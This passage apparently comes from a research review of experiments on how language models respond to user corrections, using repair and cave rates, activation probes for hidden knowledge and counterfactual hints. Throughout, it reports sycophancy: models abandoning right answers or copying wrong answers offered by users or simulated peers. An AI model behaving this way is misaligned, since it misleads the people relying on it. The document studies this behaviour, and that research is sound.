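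The student had up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong attempt, the teacher, which was not shown the correct answer, described the most important mistake without giving the answer. In other runs, the student either wrote its own feedback or was only asked to revise its solution. The table gives the average rise in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Retrying without feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher |
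|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain seen with the best teacher. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

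The grid-puzzle row is less reliable than the others. On its first attempt, before any feedback, Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles in the retry run but 53.3% in the run with its own feedback, so something other than feedback must have differed between the two runs.

The averages combine student models that behaved very differently. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-27B gained 49.6 points by retrying and 59.0 with its best teacher, so it could find most of the corrections by itself. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.2 points by retrying and 40.8 with its best teacher, so it often couldn't find its mistake but could use an explanation of it. GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.3 points by retrying and 15.0 with a teacher. The feedback added almost nothing, either because the remaining problems were too hard for the model or because it didn't use the feedback.

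The choice of student accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, depending on the task, and the choice of teacher for 1% to 13%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because a student's gain includes what it would have gained by retrying alone, and a model with 1 billion parameters will gain much less from that than one with 27 billion. The teacher also mattered, since for a given student the best one raised final accuracy by an average of 9 to 16 points more than the worst.

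Each student could see its latest attempt when it retried, so the retries were not fresh samples. If the other models behave like Qwen3-8B on mathematics, fresh conversations would have produced more right answers, and the retry column understates what the students could do unaided.

### Does more room to reason help?

When Lee allowed longer replies to the objection, Qwen3-4B repaired 43% of its wrong answers instead of 12%. Guessing can't explain the higher figure, because a model that abandoned every wrong answer and picked one of the other three options at random would repair only 33%.

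The objection itself may have done little to correct the model's answers. Lee took the model's first answer directly from the probabilities of the four answer letters, before the model could write any reasoning, so its reply to the objection was its first chance to reason about the question. Simply asking it to reason step by step might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this. The result does show that the model could work out many answers it had first got wrong, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain those errors.

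The repair and cave rates together show when objecting helps overall. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the repair rate and k the cave rate. The wrong answers, 1 − a of the total, yield (1 − a)c new right ones, while the model loses ak of its right answers:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below the break-even accuracy:

a < c / (c + k)

With longer replies, Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% on MMLU, with a repair rate of 43.2% and a cave rate of 13.6%:

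change = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057

break-even accuracy = 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136) ≈ 76%

The objection therefore raised accuracy by 5.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The break-even accuracy also shows how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model changed right and wrong answers equally often and picked each new option at random, a third of its changes to wrong answers would correct them. Then c would be a third of k, and the break-even accuracy would be 25%, the same as guessing. Qwen3-4B's 76% is far above that. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

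*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three versions of a chemistry model. When told they were wrong, the models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and repaired only about 6% of their wrong ones. Their break-even accuracies, at which repairs would offset losses, were between 17% and 22%, but their accuracies after a neutral request to review the answer were 28% to 41%. Telling them they were wrong lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points compared with the neutral request.

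The chemistry results also show that a low repair rate alone is not evidence of obstinacy. These models readily gave up right answers, so they were hardly stubborn, but they seldom produced a better answer when they were wrong.

### Lucky answers and missing ones

A right answer that appears rarely may be a guess. If a model asked to count letters gives the correct answer, "four", five times in a hundred, but says "two" and "five" about as often, it is probably choosing among plausible small numbers. Testing similar questions helps distinguish ability from luck, because a model that can count letters should beat guessing on other words as well. For mathematics, a grader can also check whether the reasoning leads to the answer.

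When the right answer never appears, the result is just as hard to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but never output it. On some questions, a model's activations favour the right answer over every alternative, even though that answer never appears in 1,000 samples.

Producing an answer can also be much harder than checking one. Few people could find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them. Similarly, a model that fails a hundred times to find an answer may still recognise it when a user supplies it, so repeated failures do not excuse rejecting a correction that the model could have checked.

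## Does the model hold the right answer internally?

A model may internally distinguish the right answer from wrong ones even if it never writes the right one. Researchers look for this with a probe, which scores possible answers using the model's activations rather than its output. If a model keeps saying that "seventeen" has three e's after being corrected, but a probe scores "four" above "three", ignorance alone is a less likely reason for rejecting the correction.

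### How to build a probe

*LUMOS* (2026) takes one right and one wrong answer to each training question. It runs the question through the model with each answer in turn and records the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer.

A model produces separate activations at each layer, or stage of its computation. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and produces 3,584 numbers per token at each. The researchers train one probe per layer by logistic regression, which looks for weights that bring this score close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones:

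probe score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model. The researchers choose the layer whose probe does best on a development set, then test that probe on new questions.

The test questions must cover facts the probe wasn't trained on, or it could score well by memorising. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed test questions from the training set. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. Otherwise a probe that had learned who A was married to could have answered who A's spouse was married to.

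The choice of wrong answers also affects what the probe learns. If experimenters invent them, many will be answers the model would never give, and the probe may learn to tell likely text from unlikely text. If they label the model's own answers, most right answers will come from familiar questions and most wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe may learn to detect familiarity.

To avoid both problems, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, and sampled at a high temperature until the model also gave a wrong answer. They did not test whether the other methods would have misled the probe.

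### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a right answer above a wrong one. It is normally computed across answers to different questions, so a probe can do well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on any single question.

Suppose a model gets nine of ten easy questions right and one of ten hard ones. A probe gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. There are 10 right and 10 wrong answers, which make 100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the wrong answer is higher in one. Ties count half:

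AUROC = (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

That looks like a good probe, but it would give "three" and "four" the same score.

### How *Inside-Out* defines knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and measure how often the right one scores higher:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

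Different wordings of the right answer count separately. The definition was made for facts, but the arithmetic works equally well for the letters in "seventeen". These numbers are invented:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| "three" (wrong) | 80% | 0.40 |
| "four" (right) | 12% | 0.45 |
| "five" (wrong) | 5% | 0.10 |
| "two" (wrong) | 2% | 0.05 |
| "4" (right) | 1% | 0.35 |

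Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. By probability, "four" beats "five" and "two", while "4" beats nothing:

K from the output = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

By probe score, "four" beats all three wrong answers, and "4" beats "five" and "two":

K from the probe = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The relative gap is (5/6 − 2/6) / (2/6), or 150%. The probe scores are all below 0.5, but K depends only on their order.

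Gekhman and colleagues say a model has "hidden knowledge" if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tried three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model would judge a proposed answer correct.

### What *Inside-Out* found

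The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Such answers are hard to guess. For each question, each model generated its most likely answer and then 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The samples lacked the dataset's answer for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the list of sampled answers.

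Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right. Human checkers found it more than 99% accurate, but that figure is misleadingly high because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about sixty to one. On questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The probe had a higher K than the best output score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and in Llama it came much closer to the probe than the other two did. Asking Llama to check an answer therefore recovered much of what the probe found.

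One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

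For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the dataset's answer, but the probe scored that answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%. Resampling alone would have suggested that the model did not know these answers.

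Some of these cases could be luck, because a right answer can easily rank above a short list of wrong ones. With four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random order would put a given right answer above all of them one time in five.

The probe also failed often. When it chose among the 1,000 samples, it was right on 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's most likely answer. Even with the dataset's answer added to the list, it was right on only 32%, so many of the models' errors may well have been knowledge gaps.

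### Could the probe be detecting difficult questions?

If a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly only because some questions are harder than others, a probe trained on a different model's activations should do about as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded activations at the end of each question, before any answer, and trained probes to predict each model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's.

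On the full test sets, probes predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's activations as from its own. This held for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics, so a probe can predict Llama's errors without using Llama's activations.

When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on three factual datasets kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. A model tends to be right about people and places it has often read about, so these probes may mostly be detecting that familiarity.

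But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success usually predicts Llama's too, even if each model has separate information about its own memory. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On these questions, a model's own activations did better than other models' for facts but not for mathematics. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect score. In a repeat that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the AUROC gain was 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the factual datasets.

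Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the comparison puts the probe on Gemma's activations at a disadvantage. It was trained on all questions, where signs that Gemma will succeed usually mean that Llama will too. On questions that only one model gets right, those signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information in Gemma's activations rather than anything special in Llama's.

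The objection applies most directly to probes that score one answer per question. Yang and Jia compared kept and withdrawn answers to different questions, so familiarity may account for some of the difference in probe scores. The objection doesn't apply to the *Inside-Out* results in the same way, because a question's difficulty is the same for all its answers and can't rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

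### Could the information already be in the output probabilities?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as a reversed condition or two swapped nouns. The model answered yes every time, so it was right exactly half the time and seemed unable to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

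A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data. The researchers also examined the model's logits, the raw scores that determine each token's probability. The margin is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero.

Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The model answers yes to all four because every margin is above zero. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so raising the threshold from zero to 3.5 would make every answer right.

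Similarly, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887 in the experiment, with no probe and no training. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures not used to choose the threshold. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, mainly by shifting the margins towards zero.

The gap between probe and margin also shrank in larger models, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion, but it did not vanish. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

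The control is therefore to compare a probe with the output margin on the same questions. Villuri and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Margin | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks answers well | Ranks answers well | The information reaches the output, but the threshold is in the wrong place |
| Close to guessing | Ranks answers well | The information is in the activations but does not reach the output |
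| Close to guessing | Close to guessing | The probe finds no information that the output lacks |

One experiment checked that the method could also return a negative result. The small model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the true end points of other paths, so a position could not be identified as wrong without the moves. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing. With two or three moves, the scores were 0.59 and 0.70.

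A fixed threshold error can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out* either, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. But Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output scores and used each without any training, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. A classifier trained on the same labels to combine the three output scores would be a fairer comparison.

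The margin test would also work for rejected corrections. An experimenter could show a model valid and invalid corrections and ask whether each is right. The model might answer no every time but still have a higher yes-no margin for the valid ones. Its output would then contain the information needed to tell them apart, and the rejections would come from the threshold. This would not show that training had made the model stubborn, because a bias toward one answer can exist before post-training. In the logic experiment, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to almost everything.

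### Could the wording of the answer give it away?

A probe reads activations produced by the answer's text, so it can pick up clues visible in that text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were obviously wrong.

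Even in the yes-or-no task, a probe scored 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without the premises, presumably because some invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves.

The same concern applies to *Inside-Out*. All the right answers in the probe's training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling at high temperature. The answers the researchers added by hand also came from the dataset. The probe may therefore have learned something about how names are written in the dataset. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers would show how much this matters.

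Another control is to probe the model before it states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be right. On replies that had not stated an answer by then, the probe's AUROC was 0.758.

### Wrong answers that look right internally

A probe may work worst on the errors that matter most here, those that come from strong associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish these from errors that are closer to guesses. In their example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has so often read the two names together. The same association would lead it to answer correctly if asked where he studied.

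To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model answers. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did, on average, for right answers, they classed the error as an association. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers met this test, and the share was higher for well-known subjects.

Methods based on internal signals detected errors from association poorly, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, sometimes no better than guessing. They detected the other errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, whether or not it is true.

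A model might be especially unlikely to drop such an answer when corrected, though these experiments did not test that. If so, a probe would often score the wrong answer as correct, and an experimenter might blame miscalibrated confidence when the model had learned a false association. Comparing the probe's scores for different answers to the same question would help, because "Honolulu" might still score above "Chicago" even when both score highly.

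### Can the model use what the probe finds?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can decode a property that later layers never use. To find out whether they use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, did this with 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a medical hazard. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45% of the hazards in its replies. The researchers then pushed the model's activations in the direction that distinguished the hazards it had caught from those it had missed. The strongest push corrected 24% of the misses but undid 6% of the correct detections.

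The gap between the probe and the replies is smaller than it seems. The software that graded the replies missed some warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor, and better grading raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's AUROC and the replies' detection rate also measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

The probe may also have detected the style of the text. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. We calculate that a classifier given only each case's source would have an AUROC of 0.83.

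In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used a probe to test whether the first token of the right answer was easier to decode from the model's middle layers than the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. As a control, they trained an identical probe on random labels to show how well a probe can do with nothing real to learn. In many failures, the right first token was decodable, but the model output a different one.

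They then edited the final activations to give that token as much support as right answers usually had. In most of the models, this made the token the top choice for the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, since a model pushed into starting with "Max" does not necessarily go on to write "Bruch".

Other edits have worked better. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found one part of the activations that indicated the correct option and another that indicated the option the model would choose. Adjusting the second to match the first raised accuracy. Models can therefore use some of the information that probes find, at least when they are given all the options.

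A different prompt may be enough to bring the information out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this without probes, which let them include models whose activations are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them.

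To meet the strict standard for recall, a model had to answer four questions about the fact correctly more than half the time, including two that asked for it in reverse, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

Models answered reversed questions less accurately than direct ones but were no worse at picking the right option from a list. So a model that can't recall a band's name may still recognise it when a user supplies it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge the model can recognise but not recall, and that the right context could bring it out.

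### What a positive result means for a rejected correction

If a probe reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and the text alone can't explain the ranking, then the model's activations contain information that separates the right answer from the wrong one, which is evidence against pure ignorance.

It doesn't follow that the model could have used that information to accept the correction, or that it is withholding the answer. The result would be the same if the information were lost before it reached the output. Some researchers train probes to detect deception itself, which is a different and harder task.

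A poor probe result doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer either. A linear probe can find only information that can be read from a weighted sum of the activations, and it may have been trained on too few examples or on the wrong layer.

None of these experiments included a user who corrected the model. A correction changes the activations, and a probe's score can rise after a message even on answers that stay wrong. To explain why a model rejected a particular correction, an experimenter would need to score both the model's answer and the corrected one, before and after the user objects.

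P(True) is a useful first check because it needs only the output probabilities. The experimenter opens a new conversation, shows the model its original answer and the corrected one separately, and asks whether each is correct. If the model gives the corrected answer a higher probability of being correct, it can recognise the better answer, and it probably rejected the correction for some reason other than a knowledge gap.

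## What changes when the user supplies a correct answer, a wrong answer or none?

Counterfactual hints can show whether a model that fails to produce the right answer still recognises it when a user suggests it. For example, a model might count three e's in "seventeen". If it switches to four when the user suggests four, but keeps three when the user suggests five, it can probably tell the two suggestions apart.

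### How to run the comparison

The experimenter makes several copies of a conversation in which the model has already answered, and ends each copy with a different message:

- a request to answer again
- agreement ("yes, that's right")
- a bare objection ("I think that's wrong")
- the correct answer ("it's four")
- a plausible wrong answer that the model did not give ("it's five")
- evidence that contains the correct answer
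- evidence on the same subject that does not contain it

Some models change their answers just because they are asked again, so the experiment also needs a control. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation without the user's objection but kept the request for a final answer. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer up to 26% of the time.

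The position and length of a hint also affect the error rate. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, added notes naming a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost always got right. The error rate was 21.7% when the note came after the options and 10.9% when it came before the question, in the system message. Adding unrelated sentences about everyday topics lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, so an experiment that compares a short answer with a long piece of evidence also needs filler text as a control.

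The wrong answer should also be plausible. Few models would accept that "seventeen" has forty e's, so rejecting that suggestion doesn't show whether they recognise four as the correct count.

### Four possible outcomes

For each question the model first got wrong, the experimenter can record whether the model accepts the correct answer and whether, in a separate copy of the conversation, it accepts a different wrong answer. The table shows which explanation each outcome favours and gives invented counts for two models that each got 100 questions wrong.

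| Correct answer | Different wrong answer | Explanation it favours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | The model recognises the right answer but may have been unable to recall it | 5 | 50 |
| Accepts | Accepts | Knowledge gap (it can't tell them apart) or sycophancy | 55 | 10 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Miscalibrated confidence if the first answer had a high probability; trained stubbornness if it did not | 37 | 38 |
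| Rejects | Accepts | The model has learned something false that favours the wrong answer, or the answer key is wrong | 3 | 2 |

Both models repair 60 of their errors when the user supplies the right answer. But model A also accepts the wrong answer 58 times, so its repairs are little evidence that it recognises right answers. Model B accepts the wrong answer only 12 times. The difference between the two counts, 2 for model A and 48 for model B, roughly indicates how often recognising the right answer mattered.

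A model may accept one suggested answer and reject another by chance, so each question needs several runs and more than one wrong answer. Experimenters should also keep separate counts of refusals and of answers that are neither correct nor the user's. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted on a wrong answer although the prompt contained complete evidence for the right one. A GPT-OSS model lost 67 of 468 right answers, but it adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and declined to answer in 34.

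Few experiments offer a wrong answer on questions the model already got wrong. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) did this by adding a supposed expert's wrong answer to each question. The older model GPT-4 got 28% of the questions wrong unaided. It switched from its own wrong answer to the expert's on 17% of all questions, or about three-fifths of those it had got wrong. The experiment offered no correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would have accepted one.

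### The answer matters more than the objection

Tran ran most of these follow-ups on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. The percentages below are calculated from Tran's counts.

| User's follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 (5%) | 12 (10%) |
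| Agrees | 2 (2%) | 8 (7%) |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 (15%) | 71 (60%) |
| States the correct answer | 57 (70%) | 10 (8%) |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 (80%) | 15 (13%) |
| States a wrong answer | 1 (1%) | 77 (65%) |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 (25%) |

Supplying the correct answer repaired more errors than objecting did. Stating the correct answer without an objection repaired 57 errors, while an objection without an answer repaired 12 and overturned most of the right answers. The pattern held across 27 everyday rewordings. In nearly all the combinations of model and question set that Tran tested, stating the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Stating the correct answer also appeared to overturn some right answers, but most of these cases were scoring errors.

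When a user objects without supplying an answer, the model often makes another mistake. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong answers after three kinds of follow-up, one of them misleading, and replaced another 20% to 29% with new wrong answers.

Tran's counts can't fill in the four-outcome table because they record both a repeated error and a new one as still wrong. The experiment also required short answers, with no room for reasoning. On school mathematics problems in the same format, stating the correct answer fixed 44% of the errors that remained after a first request to answer again, while "Try again" fixed 10%.

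### Errors that survive being asked again

Tran then followed the 81 errors for longer. When the user kept asking it to answer again, the model had corrected one of them by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. It corrected none in a fresh chat. When the user said it could abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. When the user stated the correct answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. A hedged statement worked about as well as a confident one.

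The result for fresh chats is weaker than it looks, because Tran's software always chose the most likely token, so it would tend to repeat the old answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reworded questions when asking models a second time, to avoid this problem. Resampling at a higher temperature would show whether Qwen could reach any of the 81 answers without help.

Tran repeated the test on more questions and other models. Before starting, Tran decided to count a follow-up that supplied no answer as a success if its repair rate reached 15%.

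| Model | Persistent errors | Best follow-up without an answer | Correct answer stated | Retrieved sentence with the answer | Retrieved sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set | 81 | 6% | 78% | 67% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 5% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 160 | 9% | 89% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 139 | 1% | 55% | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 10% | 92% | 69% | 11% |

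No follow-up without an answer reached a rate of 15% under the planned scoring. The highest rate usually came from a user message saying "I don't know", which reached exactly 15% for Llama under a different grading method. With about 300 new errors per model, Tran could rule out a rate of 15% for every follow-up except "I don't know".

Mistral's last three figures come from a grading model that checked the full text of each answer. The original software looked only for the correct name, so if the correct answer was Edward Hopper, it would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". It put Mistral's repair rate at 72%, compared with 55% from the grading model. When the user presented the correct answer as a note found by a search, the software's rate was 71% and the grading model's was 25%, so Mistral sometimes repeated the right answer without accepting it.

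For the retrieval test, a search program picked one sentence from documents about the question. The top-ranked sentence corrected only 22% to 27% of errors, mainly because it often lacked the answer. Sentences without the answer also led models to abandon 22% to 70% of their right answers, depending on the model.

These results don't show that models ignore evidence unless it names the answer. A sentence about a painter's childhood may not help identify who painted a certain picture, in which case it shouldn't change the model's answer. A fairer test would use sentences that imply the right answer without naming it.

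### Four measures of confidence that disagree

Tran measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence before and after each follow-up using its stated confidence, the average probability of the tokens in its answer, a probe and P(True). Tran trained the probe on the model's first answers and left it unchanged. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
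|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking the model to answer again lowered its stated confidence and raised its token probabilities, but repaired no errors. The averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. After a correct suggestion, P(True) rose by 0.15 on repaired answers and fell by 0.41 on answers scored as lost.

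P(True) was the best of the four measures at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after a user had argued for a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence, 0.65 for the probe and 0.63 for token probability. Before the user's argument, the probe and token probability had both matched P(True), at about 0.85.

On the 81 persistent errors, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 when the user asked again, as if the answers had become more likely to be right. It also rose when the model adopted a correct answer, and fell when a user talked the model out of one. Tran concludes that the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

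That conclusion holds for few of the models. The rise of 0.38 came from questions in the probe's training data. On new questions, the probe's score for persistent errors still rose for Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.32) and Llama 3 8B (by 0.20), but it hardly changed for Qwen2-7B and fell for Mistral 7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell after a request to answer again and rose after agreement.

The probe also failed to predict which errors would persist after the user stated the correct answer. In the three models where Tran checked this, its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.62, and all three results were consistent with guessing.

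### Does accepting an answer show knowledge?

A model that repeated every answer users suggested would correct its errors whenever users supplied the correct answer, but without recognising any of them as errors. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found that SmolLM3-3B, a small model, accepted every suggested answer, whether correct or wrong.

Tran's copying rates are consistent with the same explanation. On two of the question sets, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the supplied answer word for word in 70% to 91% of their repairs, but someone who understood the correction would also say "four". When Tran supplied an alternative name for the right answer, Qwen repaired 77% of its errors and used that wording only about half the time, so some replies involved more than copying.

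Models copy wrong answers just as readily. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that several other models agreed on a different answer. On short factual questions, models abandoned 71% of their right answers when the group unanimously gave a wrong one, and they replaced 88% of the abandoned answers with an exact copy of the group's answer.

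Comparing how often a model accepts correct and wrong suggestions is therefore more informative than the repair rate alone. Nee and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 80% of correct suggestions and gave up 8% of its right answers after wrong suggestions. This difference may not show that the model recognizes correct answers, because the study used a design from Sinha's *SycoBench-600* (2026) that suggests correct answers only where the model was wrong and wrong answers only where it was right. Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so they may yield more often on those questions even if they don't recognize the suggestion as correct.

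Suppose a model recognises nothing but accepts any suggestion 80% of the time when it is unsure and 10% of the time when it is sure. If it is unsure of all its wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones, then:

correct suggestions accepted = 80%

wrong suggestions accepted = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Uncertainty alone would produce the entire 56-point gap. Offering both correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions the model initially got wrong, as in the four-outcome table, avoids this problem.

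Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) report in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong suggestions have more effect than right ones. They showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six were wrong, the models' cave rate was 62.9%, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed. When all six were right, the repair rate was 51.5%, compared with 32.7%. However, three of the six peers in the comparison group already gave the right answer, so the 32.7% already includes some of the help. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder.

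The models differed greatly in how often they accepted their peers' answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted them almost every time, correcting 98% of its errors when all the peers were right and losing 96% of its right answers when all were wrong. Gemma 2 9B corrected only 5% of its errors, even when all six peers gave the right answer.

Ni's experiment gives better evidence of recognition. It includes 100 borderline questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in three to five of seven trial runs. When given a note with the correct answer, the model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 21.4% without a note. When given a note with a wrong answer, it changed 27.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.2% without a note. Both results come from the same pool of questions, and the wrong note named the wrong option the model was most likely to choose.

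In those tests the prompt did not contain the model's earlier answer. When Ni included the model's own wrong reasoning, the same correct note fixed only 23.3% of the errors. The drop could come from copying from the prompt or from a tendency to stick to earlier answers. It can't come from a knowledge gap, because the model and the questions were the same.

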